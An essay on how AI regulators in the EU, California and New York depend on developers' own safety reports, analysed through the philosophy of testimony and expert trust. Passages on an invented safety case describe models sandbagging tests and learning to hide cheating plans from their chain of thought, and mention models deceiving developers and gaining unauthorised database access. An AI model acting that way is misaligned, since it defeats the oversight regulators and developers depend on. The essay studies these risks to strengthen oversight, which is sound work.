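# Regulators' reliance on AI developers' reports about their own systems

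## What a regulator takes on a developer's word

Governments that oversee advanced AI get most of their evidence from the companies they oversee. A company that trains a large AI model also tests it for dangerous abilities, keeps records of its training, and monitors how its staff use it before outsiders can. It then writes up its findings, which public officials use to decide what, if anything, to do about the model.

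The developer is the company that makes claims about the safety of its AI systems, and the regulator is the public body that must decide whether to accept them. In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In California it is the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York, from January 2027, it is an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. An outside reviewer is a person or organisation, not part of the developer, that examines the developer's claims, whether or not a regulator asked it to.

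Philosophers use the word testimony for any statement, spoken or written, that one person offers another as true. A developer's technical report is testimony in this sense, just as a witness's answer in court is. Someone who believes the report because the developer has the evidence, without having that evidence herself, is epistemically dependent on the developer. Such dependence is ordinary. People learn their own date of birth this way, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that relying on experts can be rational even for someone who never sees their evidence. But dependence comes in degrees, and a regulator's can involve several steps. The official relies on the report's author, who relied on the engineers who ran the tests, who relied on software to score the answers. If a mistake occurs at any step, the official may be unable to tell it from a real finding.

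Lawmakers have knowingly written this dependence into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach behind California's law on the most advanced ("frontier") models. The state trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. How hard it is to verify those claims depends on why the regulator cannot look for itself.

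### Access, skill and selection

Regulators often can't access a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), its training logs or the transcripts of staff using it, because these are all stored on the developer's machines. Without that access, even an official with a doctorate in machine learning has to rely on the developer's account of what they contain.

A regulator that has a developer's files may still lack the expertise to judge them. Suppose the developer hands over ten thousand pages of a model's answers to questions about virology. Someone has to decide whether those answers would help a person make a weapon, and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Schwab complains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's new office lacks this expertise. That may be normal for a new office,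 and funding could change it.

Selection is the least obvious of the three sources of dependence. The regulator can read and understand everything it receives, but the developer chose what to send. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the danger threshold on a noisy test. If the developer runs the test once and reports the result, the regulator wrongly sees a pass 20% of the time. If the developer runs it ten times, with independent results, and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The reported score is accurate in both cases. A team that looks for a bug after every alarming result, and stops looking after a reassuring one, produces much the same effect even if nobody intends to mislead.

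These sources differ in what would fix them. Hiring experts fixes a lack of skill but doesn't give the regulator access to the developer's files, and access doesn't help a regulator that lacks the skill to interpret them. Selection can remain a problem even when the regulator has both, because a small team of experts with full access to a developer's servers will still ask the developer's staff where to look.

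A developer reports on itself, about a product it wants to sell, from evidence it holds. An outside reviewer sees that evidence only if the developer agrees or a law compels access. The usual example of dependence on experts, a patient who trusts a doctor, differs from this because the patient mostly lacks skill, not control of the evidence. She cannot read the scan, but she can go to another doctor, who can order a new one, and the first doctor cannot prevent it. The first doctor is also reporting on somebody else. A surgeon who earns a fee from the operation he recommends is closer to the developer's position. People advise each other to get a second opinion in such cases, but a regulator without access to the developer's evidence has no easy way of getting one.

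### One safety case and its five claims

Developers can present their claims in a safety case. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. They note that for frontier models the argument is typically that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

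An invented example of the kind that argues from inability will serve from here on. A developer wants to release a new model, and argues that the model cannot give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Its safety case reports five claims:

- C1: The model scored below the danger threshold on a test of that ability.
- C2: The version that the developer tested is the version that it deploys.
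- C3: Training never penalised the model's chain of thought for what it revealed.
- C4: No unreported test gave a worse result.
- C5: The developer knows of no serious incident in its internal use of the model.

Most of the argument depends on C1. C2, C3 and C4 each rule out a way C1 could be true of a dangerous model. C2 rules out the possibility that the developer tested one version and shipped another, and C4 addresses the ten-runs problem above.

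C3 concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Testers would hope to find signs there of sandbagging, which is doing badly on a test on purpose. But if the developer marked the model down during training whenever this text revealed a plan to cheat, the model may have learned either not to cheat or to cheat without writing the plan down. In the second case, a clean chain of thought is poor evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability. C5 adds evidence from weeks or months in which the developer's staff used the model for real work.

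The evidence a regulator would have to examine differs from claim to claim. C1 and C2 concern the product's present behaviour and state. The test in C1 took place in the past, but it matters to the regulator as evidence about the model today, and the model still exists to be tested again. The same is true of C2, as long as the developer has kept the version it tested. A persistent enough regulator with the right access could in principle check both claims without relying on the developer's word.

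C3 concerns past training, and a finished model contains no readable record of what it was penalized for. Any remaining evidence is in the developer's code and logs and in its staff's memories. The word "never" makes the claim harder to verify, because a modern model goes through several stages of training, perhaps under different teams, and a clean record for one stage doesn't show that the others were clean.

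C4 and C5 assert that something does not exist. Even a thousand good test results do not establish C4, because a single bad one would refute it. To believe it, the regulator needs some reason to think that a worse result would have come to light. It also needs to know what the developer counts as a test, and whether that includes, for example, an engineer trying a few nasty questions one afternoon and not liking the answers. C5 is even harder to assess because it is a claim about what the developer knows. A developer can truthfully make it whether it monitored its staff's use closely and found nothing or did not monitor at all. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that information about what could lead up to a serious incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident,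 and it calls for companies to keep records before anything goes wrong.

So the doctor analogy fits C1 best, where much of the regulator's difficulty is judging whether the test was sound. The analogy fits steadily less well towards C5.

### What the law makes developers report

The rules that matter most here are Europe's, California's and New York's. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

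The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer may show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that signs must write a safety and security framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces risk, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and it reports its measures and processes to the AI Office in a model report. While the model is on the market, the developer must also review its own adherence to the framework at least once every twelve months and note any lapses and the reasons for them. These duties took effect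 on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and access to the model, took effect on 2 August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which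 outside evaluators took part. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

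New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require identical. They are very nearly so, but the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", while California requires only a description. New York is stricter on timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. It also needs the state office's agreement to send its internal-use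 summaries less often than every three months.

These two state laws would probably help a regulator check only part of the invented safety case. They cover C1 well, because the transparency report must include test results, though only a summary is required. For C2, a developer must issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but its own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. Neither state's list of required contents covers how a developer trains its models, so C3 would probably reach the regulator only if the developer volunteered it. For C4, both laws require a developer to report the assessments it carried out under its framework, which presumably don't include the episode with the engineer.

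The problem with C5 is a narrow definition. Under both laws, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Without such harm or an actual catastrophe, an episode counts only if the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Ziosi mentions models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. On a plain reading, a developer could have several such episodes and owe neither state an incident report. Both states also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. There are decent security reasons for this, but it means that an outsider with contrary information will not see the report and object.

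Much therefore depends on the frameworks, which the developers write themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The benchmark is demanding for a young field, and the study graded documents, which may understate what companies do in practice. Its more telling finding is that most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. A regulator cannot check whether a company kept such a promise. Schwab sees a perverse incentive in the New York law. A developer breaks the law by departing from its own framework, so the safest framework to publish is one that promises little.

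Neither New York nor California makes developers submit to outside review. Schwab reads the New York text as requiring a developer to describe how it uses third parties, but not to share their findings with the regulator. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer California laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, but developers don't have to hire any of them. This may change. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for legislation that include ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). But a pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party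 auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants stronger state rules to survive. As of 29 November 2026, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year had been a statute, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

For now, a regulator in Sacramento or Albany that received the hypothetical safety case would have the developer's account of C1 and fragments of the rest, and would have to decide whether to rely on them. Five positions differ on what else the regulator needs before relying on the developer's report: reason to think the developer has good evidence, only an absence of reasons for doubt, proof that the developer has been reliable, a law that penalizes false reports, or its own examination of the evidence.

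## Hardwig's case for relying on experts

On one view, a regulator may rely on a developer's report if it has good reason to think that the developer has good evidence. Hardwig (1985) developed the argument for this view in *Epistemic Dependence*, with laypeople in mind. He starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He asks whether the beliefs are therefore irrational.

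Suppose A has evidence for a proposition p and B has none, but B has good reasons to think A carried out the inquiry that p requires. B then has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig claims that this gives B good reasons to believe p. These reasons are odd because they are not evidence for p. By evidence Hardwig means, roughly, anything that counts towards establishing that p is true, and he denies that B has any, on two grounds. First, the case for p gets no stronger when B learns about A's evidence. Second, a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with someone who has the evidence, because deference alone cannot establish a fact.

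B may fall short of A in four ways. B has not carried out the inquiry, may lack the competence to do so and be unable ever to acquire it, may be unable to judge the merits of A's evidence, and may not even be able to understand that evidence. Hardwig says that he falls short in all four ways on relativity, which he blames on a "losing struggle with freshman calculus". A regulatory official with no scientific training might fall short in all four ways on a virology test, while a virologist in the same office might fall short only in not having carried out the test.

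Hardwig thinks that B is rational even in the worst case, because the alternative is absurd. A complex society knows far more than any one person could find out, so if believing without evidence were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that some dependence on experts has to be rational. It doesn't show that a particular B has good reasons to think that a particular A did the work properly, which is most of what is in dispute when A is a developer.

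### Thinking for oneself, and asking someone else

Hardwig argues that laypeople who tried to study and judge every subject for themselves would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". He calls this approach a romantic ideal and traces it to Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. But he concedes that a talented enough person could perhaps avoid depending on any given expert, and that people choose the subjects on which to do so.

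That concession matters more for a regulator than for a private person, because an office that oversees only a few AI models can concentrate its effort on them. If it hires specialists, they are arguably no longer laypeople in Hardwig's sense. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that the social nature of inquiry is no reason to abandon Kant's ideal entirely, and that the ideal remains appropriate for people who serve as experts.

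B could instead ask somebody about A. A patient referred to a cardiologist, for example, can ask other physicians about the local cardiologists. B then relies on A because C, who is better placed to judge, vouches for A. Hardwig says that B has then "only extended and refined this reliance". The refinement helps because C may spot an incompetent A whom B would have missed. But B now depends on C's competence and honesty too, and somebody in the chain must still have the evidence. A regulator that asks an outside reviewer to assess a developer's testers is in this position. If the reviewer only interviews the testers and reads their write-up, the regulator relies on one more person, and the evidence is still on the developer's servers.

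### A paper with 99 authors

Hardwig argues that scientists depend on one another much as laypeople depend on scientists. His example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors, on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and about 50 more on collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through millions of photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and from these isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

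Hardwig generalises from this to a scheme with five people, which fits the invented safety case rather well. Suppose one engineer knows the model scored below the danger threshold, and another knows that training never penalised its chain of thought. The head of testing takes the score from the first engineer and knows that such a low score means the model showed no dangerous ability on the test. The safety lead takes that finding from the head of testing and the fact about training from the second engineer, and concludes that the model really lacks the ability. The regulator takes this conclusion from the safety lead.

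Nobody in this chain has all the evidence that the model lacks the ability. Hardwig thinks we have to count such conclusions as knowledge anyway, or else deny that most scientific research produces knowledge. He offers two accounts of who has the knowledge. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the five people in the chain know it only as a group.

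The comparison favors the developer more than it should. Bugg expected another group to have a better technique within three years, so someone would probably have found a serious error in the charm paper even without its authors' cooperation. Hardwig admits that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems fishy, but in physics a rival with enough money can repeat it. An outsider who doubts C3 cannot go back and watch the developer train the model.

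### When a layperson may refuse to defer

Hardwig argues that a layperson who argues with an expert is in a weak position. She can raise objections, but only the expert and his colleagues can properly judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. Hardwig even says that she cannot rationally refuse to defer to people she acknowledges as experts.

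Hardwig allows some exceptions. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert whose stake in the outcome prejudices what he says. She may also refuse if he is lying, if he won't admit a mistake because doing so would damage his claim to special competence, or if he is covering for his peers or giving in to pressure from others in his field. Many people regard such objections as fallacious because they are directed at the person and not his argument. Hardwig replies that they "are not always fallacious", and he calls the exception important in many cases.

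A developer that wants to release a model has a financial interest in officials accepting its safety case, even if everyone on its staff is honest. Hardwig's argument therefore does not by itself justify a regulator in deferring to a developer. Relying on the developer's report might still be rational, but for other reasons. Anyone who cites Hardwig for the general rule that officials should defer to experts is leaving out the paragraph that applies to developers.

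Hardwig doesn't say how large an interest must be for the exception to apply. Read broadly, the exception would cover so many experts that little of the rule would remain, because physicists want promotion and surgeons earn fees from operations. He writes of an interest that prejudices testimony, so presumably a small stake isn't enough. A developer's stake is large, but it bears on some statements more than others. A company that reports a serious incident with its own model is speaking against its interest, so the exception gives a regulator little reason to doubt the report. The exception has most force against C4 and C5, where the convenient answer is that there is nothing to report. Even there, it only permits the regulator to withhold belief, since the developer may be telling the truth.

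Hardwig adds that such charges matter much more to laypeople than to an expert's peers. If a peer is biased or acting in bad faith, other peers will find him out because they can test his arguments. This suggests that a regulator could make the developer's motives matter less by becoming better able to test the developer's arguments, as a peer would.

Skill alone won't achieve that. Rolin's *Trust in Science* describes a distinction between opaque dependence, where the hearer lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence herself, and translucent dependence, where she has the expertise but left the work to somebody else. A physicist whose dependence is translucent can often ask a colleague for the data. On C3, a regulator with expert staff but no training logs has as much reason as any layperson to worry about the developer's motives.

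### Character and self-interest

Hardwig said little in his 1985 paper about what gives B good reasons to rely on A. He took up that question in a second paper, in 1991. According to Rolin, Hardwig's answer is that the reliability of B's belief depends on A's character. A has to be honest, competent and conscientious, and able to judge the limits of his own knowledge. Competence isn't a character trait, but Hardwig thinks that acquiring and maintaining it takes self-discipline and persistence.

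Those who produce a safety case may have some of these qualities and lack others. A developer that makes claim C5 without having monitored its staff may be honest, but it isn't conscientious. A test team may sincerely believe that it drew out everything the model could do, and be wrong because it is a poor judge of its own methods. Character is also harder to define in a company, where staff leave and the people who run the tests may not choose which results go into the report. Rolin notes that some philosophers prefer the term "reliance" to "trust" for groups and organisations.

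Hardwig accepts that belief of this kind is partly blind, because the reasons that make it knowledge may be ones that only other people have. Alvin Goldman and others think he exaggerates how little hearers know about their sources. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) quotes Hardwig's conclusion that scientists as a community have "no alternative to trust" and must also trust one another's character.

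The philosopher Michel Blais had already proposed an alternative in 1987. Miller and Freiman report in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that he modelled a researcher's decision to report truthfully to another as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can use a strategy called tit for tat, in which they begin honestly and then copy whatever the other player did last time. Blais argued that rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones in this way is stable and may explain how scientists cooperate.

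Suppose, for example, that two honest players get 3 points each per round, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets an honest player gets 5 while the honest player gets nothing. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who is always honest earns 30 points. One who always cheats earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, so self-interest is enough to deter constant cheating. But a player who knows which round is the last, and cheats only then, earns 32. A player who cheats every time without the other noticing earns 50.

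Hardwig replied that real science has both weaknesses. Scientists catch cheating too rarely, and deal with the same people too few times, for the game to explain their honesty. He also thought that institutions often fail to punish fraud effectively. Reforms could reduce the need for people of good character but not remove it: "There are no 'people-proof' institutions." Frost-Arnold (2013), in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*, agrees, arguing that trust in colleagues' moral motives is a key part of what makes collaboration rational. Some requests for information happen only once, and a graduate student whose supervisor takes credit for her work is in no position to retaliate.

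A large developer fits Blais's game better than many scientists do, because it deals with the same regulator over one model after another. But a developer that expects a single release to decide whether it succeeds or fails is in something like the last round, and on C3 and C4 the regulator might never learn that it had cheated. Hardwig's conclusion is also modest. Institutions that need honest people may still do a great deal to keep them honest, and how far penalties can replace character is partly an empirical question.

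Torsten Wilholt, another of the philosophers Rolin discusses, gives a different reason for thinking that trust in experts cannot rest on their self-interest alone. Whoever accepts or rejects a hypothesis under uncertainty has to decide which errors are tolerable, and that is a moral judgement. C1 involves such a judgement, because whoever set the danger threshold had to balance the risk of passing a dangerous model against the risk of holding up a harmless one. A regulator that treats a score below the threshold as good enough also accepts that judgement.

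### Is the expert's word evidence?

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p. In his view, B does have evidence for p, namely B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe it.

Almassi seems to be right. Hearing about A's evidence doesn't change that evidence, but it does change what B has to go on. Hardwig anticipated this objection and answered it in a footnote about two experts who disagree. He says that only the first expert's own evidence counts against the second expert's evidence, and that B's reason for believing the first expert does not. But a patient whose two cardiologists disagree ought to be less sure than a patient who has heard from only one, and it is hard to see why unless each opinion counts as evidence for her.

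Whether a report counts as evidence makes a practical difference to a regulator. If it does, officials can treat it as weak evidence, discounting it for the developer's interest and weighing it against whatever else they know. Otherwise they can do little except defer or refuse. Hardwig's fallback position holds even if reports are evidence. He says that B's reasons still depend on A's, however the dispute about the word "evidence" is settled, and that most of his other points need only this. If the developer ran a test badly, a regulator's good reasons for trusting the developer won't correct it.

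### What trust rests on

Kappel argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, it is unclear what trust adds, because B's justified belief about A is already enough. But members of the big collaborations that interested Hardwig often lack such reasons about one another, and then his principle doesn't apply to them. Kappel proposes that trust is a disposition to accept what a source says, and that it need not rest on any belief that the source is trustworthy. Trust can produce justified belief if the source is in fact trustworthy and the trust is "discriminating and defeater-sensitive".

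Trust is discriminating if it tends to pick out trustworthy sources. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for accepting a statement. Kappel mentions evidence that the source is generally unreliable, that it made a mistake on this occasion, or that the statement itself is false. For a regulator, the corresponding evidence might be a developer's earlier false report, the discovery that testers used the wrong version of the model, and another laboratory's finding that the model does give dangerous help.

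Kappel bases this on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why. He doesn't defend the theory, and it is a poor fit for a public body. An official who happened to trust an honest company might be justified by this standard while a colleague who trusted a dishonest one was not, and neither could show a court which of them was justified.

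Boaz Miller uses a similar pair of cases to defend Hardwig. Goldman and other critics hold that a hearer usually has indirect evidence, such as confirmation from other people or an expert's record of successful predictions. Miller replies, in Miller and Freiman's summary, that scientists sometimes announce discoveries based on defective evidence, and their colleagues cannot tell these announcements from sound ones. A colleague may have the same grounds for believing a defective announcement and a sound one but gain knowledge only from the sound one, so the difference must lie in evidence that someone else holds. Likewise, two developers could send a regulator matching reports on C1, one based on a careful test and the other on a careless one, and officials could not tell which was which even by reading them closely.

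Scientists do have ways to check whether a report deserves their trust. Miller and Freiman describe a field study of one research team whose members cross-examined their collaborators and judged them partly by their answers. In another study, laboratory physicists and similar experimenters who doubted a result came to trust it only after personal contact convinced them that their peers had the practical skill to produce it. A regulator could do some of this by questioning a developer's engineers without going through the company's lawyers or policy staff.

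Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists can do without trust. He defines relying on someone as assuming that she can speak on the basis of good reasons and is trying to, without assuming that she succeeds. Baseball managers rely in this way on hitters who miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker can rely in the same way on a hesitant stranger's directions, then ask again when he meets somebody else. Relying on a person is justified if it rests on cues that do indicate competence and intention, even if her motive for trying is selfish. Machery is writing about scientists who deal with one another, but reliance suits a regulator better than trust does because it leaves room to keep asking. However, a developer's interest in the outcome casts doubt on how hard it is trying to speak on the basis of good reasons.

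### Officials who must decide anyway

Hardwig allows a layperson to suspend belief when experts disagree, but officials often can't. In *Authority*, Willard (1990) imagines a city councillor who has to weigh a university's proposal for a genetic-engineering laboratory. Some experts say the work could lead to breakthroughs against cancer, while others warn that cancers crossed with viruses, as contagious as the common cold, could escape into the population. The councillor is well educated, but next week she will need to understand economics and engineering, and reading a hundred popular books on biotechnology would not enable her to settle the dispute. At best, she might find ten Nobel laureates on one side and only a few on the other.

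Willard thinks it is rational for her to defer to the experts. He also thinks medieval logicians had a good objection to arguments from authority, which is that they cut off debate. His example is an expert who insists that only nuclear engineers may judge the safety of nuclear power. An AI developer could similarly insist that only experts may judge its models, and it would have the further advantage of holding the evidence. An official who answers every criticism of a model by citing the developer's report will discourage critics who might have found something wrong with it. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) raises a related doubt about Hardwig's account. It contrasts trust within science with knowledge imposed by an unaccountable institution, and suggests that his account applies to democratic practice less well than philosophers have assumed.

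Willard wants officials to be good at deciding "how expert testimony shall be taken" rather than to master every field, which he considers impossible and wasteful. They need to know how a field chooses and monitors its experts, and to notice when a claim that specialists still dispute is presented to the public as settled. He thinks an organisation can have this competence even if none of its members does, though he concedes that his essay offers few remedies. An official with no knowledge of virology could still ask who set the threshold in C1, whether anyone on the test team disagreed with the conclusion, and whether the summary included that disagreement. The developer's staff would answer these questions, so she would have to decide how to take that testimony too.

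## Accepting a report unless there is reason to doubt it

When an official asks a developer for the name of the person who set the danger threshold in C1, she will probably believe the answer. She may have no evidence that the person answering is honest or well informed, but she has no reason to think otherwise. Some philosophers hold that this is enough, because people are justified in believing what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Hardwig set a stricter standard, under which the official needs good reasons to think that her source has good evidence.

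The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended accepting what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, quotes his warning that most people, if they examined every statement before believing it, would find no reason to believe "the thousandth part" of what they hear. David Hume disagreed. He thought we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts.

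C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has done enough checking to support Hume's view. If the argument counts only a person's own checks, the sample is tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes Coady's point that few people have made the observations behind their belief that the stars are immensely distant. If the argument counts everyone's checks, each person knows about other people's checks only through reports, so the argument for relying on testimony already relies on it.

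Coady also argued that testimony could not all be false. If a community's reports never matched the facts, a visitor could not work out what its words meant, or even that they were reports. But both arguments concern testimony in general, so one kind of report could still be mostly false, and a person could check that kind while taking other people's word for everything else. Elizabeth Fricker's rival view starts from this possibility.

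### Where a review has to start

Coady's argument about checking is strongest at the start of a regulator's review. Suppose a safety case and its appendices contain 2,000 factual statements, and an official needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Most of the statements give mundane details, such as the date of the test, the number of questions, and the software that scored the answers. Checking them also means relying on more testimony. If the official asks for the log that shows the date, an employee has to find it and tell her it is the right one, and she has to trust that somebody else set the server's clock correctly.

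A regulator who demanded proof of every sentence in a developer's report could never begin, so she has to take a great deal on trust and choose what to question. But this only means that she must accept some statements provisionally. She might accept that a test had 300 questions so that she can plan a second test, which is a much smaller step than accepting that the model is safe to release.

### Burge's principle and the liar

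Tyler Burge stated the best-known modern version of this default in 1993. According to his acceptance principle, anyone who understands what another person presents as true may accept it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He calls this an entitlement, which a person can have without being able to cite anything in support of it.

Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for accepting a report unless there is reason to doubt it. Intelligible statements come from rational beings, so they are a sign of a rational source. Rational beings perceive, remember and reason well enough to have mostly true beliefs, so a rational source is a sign of truth. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, although either step can fail in particular circumstances.

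Burge recognized the objection that a rational speaker may lie when lying serves his interests. He replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar goes against that function and is to that extent not fully rational, even if the lie serves him. A hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying if she has no "special reason to suspect" that he is.

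Graham accepts the principle but doubts Burge's defence of it, because something can have a function and seldom perform it. Most of the alarms from a rabbit's danger-detecting mechanism may be false, yet the mechanism works often enough to keep rabbits alive. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth, it doesn't follow that speakers usually tell the truth. The alternative is that speakers are reliable because of contingent facts about human social life. Those facts may well hold for Graham's example, a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and has no reason to lie. Burge's argument doesn't establish whether they also hold for a company that wants approval for a product.

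Regulators should worry more about another feature of Burge's account. The entitlement to believe testimony depends on how reliable testimony is in normal conditions, and a hearer keeps it even if conditions are no longer normal, as long as she hasn't noticed. For example, someone who believes a habitual liar is still entitled to do so if she has seen no sign that he lies. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to blame her, but a regulator could meet it and still clear a dangerous model.

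### What a signature adds

Defenders of the assurance view explain differently why a person's word counts. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker who explicitly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Suppose an official visiting a developer notices a low score on a screen that an engineer left on. The score is evidence, but she alone is responsible for what she concludes from it. If the engineer tells her that the model scored below the threshold, he becomes answerable to her, and she has a right to complain if the claim is false.

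Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he does not treat her word as a reason to believe it, he slights her, unless his doubt is about her watch. He would not necessarily slight her if he had only overheard her telling someone else.

Companies can take on this responsibility by signing a representation, which in auditing is a formal statement by company staff that certain facts hold. If an executive signs one covering C1 to C5, the regulator has a specific person to question and, if necessary, blame. The executive may also check more carefully before signing, which makes the statement more likely to be true. But this only reflects how people ordinarily behave when they have something to lose, and it depends heavily on the legal penalties. Signing doesn't change what happened during training, so an executive who signs C3 in good faith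 may still be taking responsibility for a false statement.

Supporters of the assurance view can accept this. Moran allows that an assurance may give the hearer a bad reason as well as a good one, depending on the circumstances. Hinchman says that trust is unreasonable if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of untrustworthiness that the hearer ought to have, even if she does not have it. An official therefore cannot keep her right to believe a report by leaving its appendices unread. The evidence she ought to have presumably grows with her powers, so the European AI Office, which can now request access to a model, has less excuse for not having seen it.

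The assurance view is less helpful for deciding how much to believe. Suppose the official reads a leaked message in which one engineer tells another that the virology test was too easy to cheat on. The engineer wasn't addressing her, so on Hinchman's account she overhears the claim, and the message gives her only ordinary evidence. It would still be sensible for her to give it more weight than the signed report, because its author wasn't trying to persuade a regulator.

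Speakers can also imply a claim to avoid being answerable for it. A developer might write that its tests "did not show" a dangerous ability and leave readers to conclude that the model lacks it. If that conclusion is wrong, the developer still has not said anything false. An official could ask the developer to state the conclusion outright and see whether anyone there will sign it.

The kind of trust that the assurance view describes may not suit a regulator. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other person will deliver, and affective trust, which includes the expectation that he will deliver because he ought to. Only affective trust leaves room for betrayal, and close monitoring seems to destroy it. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight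 home doesn't secretly follow his car, but a regulator has to be free to monitor a developer. Dormandy (2020) argues in *Introduction* that dealings founded on self-interest involve only reliance. A buyer who pulls out of a house sale, for example, causes annoyance but not a sense of betrayal. An official can rely on a developer in this way and still keep asking, like Machery's lost hiker.

### Who speaks when a company reports

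If a report counts because somebody takes responsibility for it, the regulator needs to know who that is. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, distinguishes two ways a group can assert something. Its members can act together, like castaways who jointly spell out a call for help in the sand. Far more often, a spokesperson with the authority to speak for the group makes the assertion. The group can then assert something that no member has asserted, and the group has to answer for it. A spokesperson can acquire authority through a vote or a contract, or because nobody in the group objects when she regularly speaks to the press for it. On this account, a developer cannot disown a report from its policy team because its engineers never saw it.

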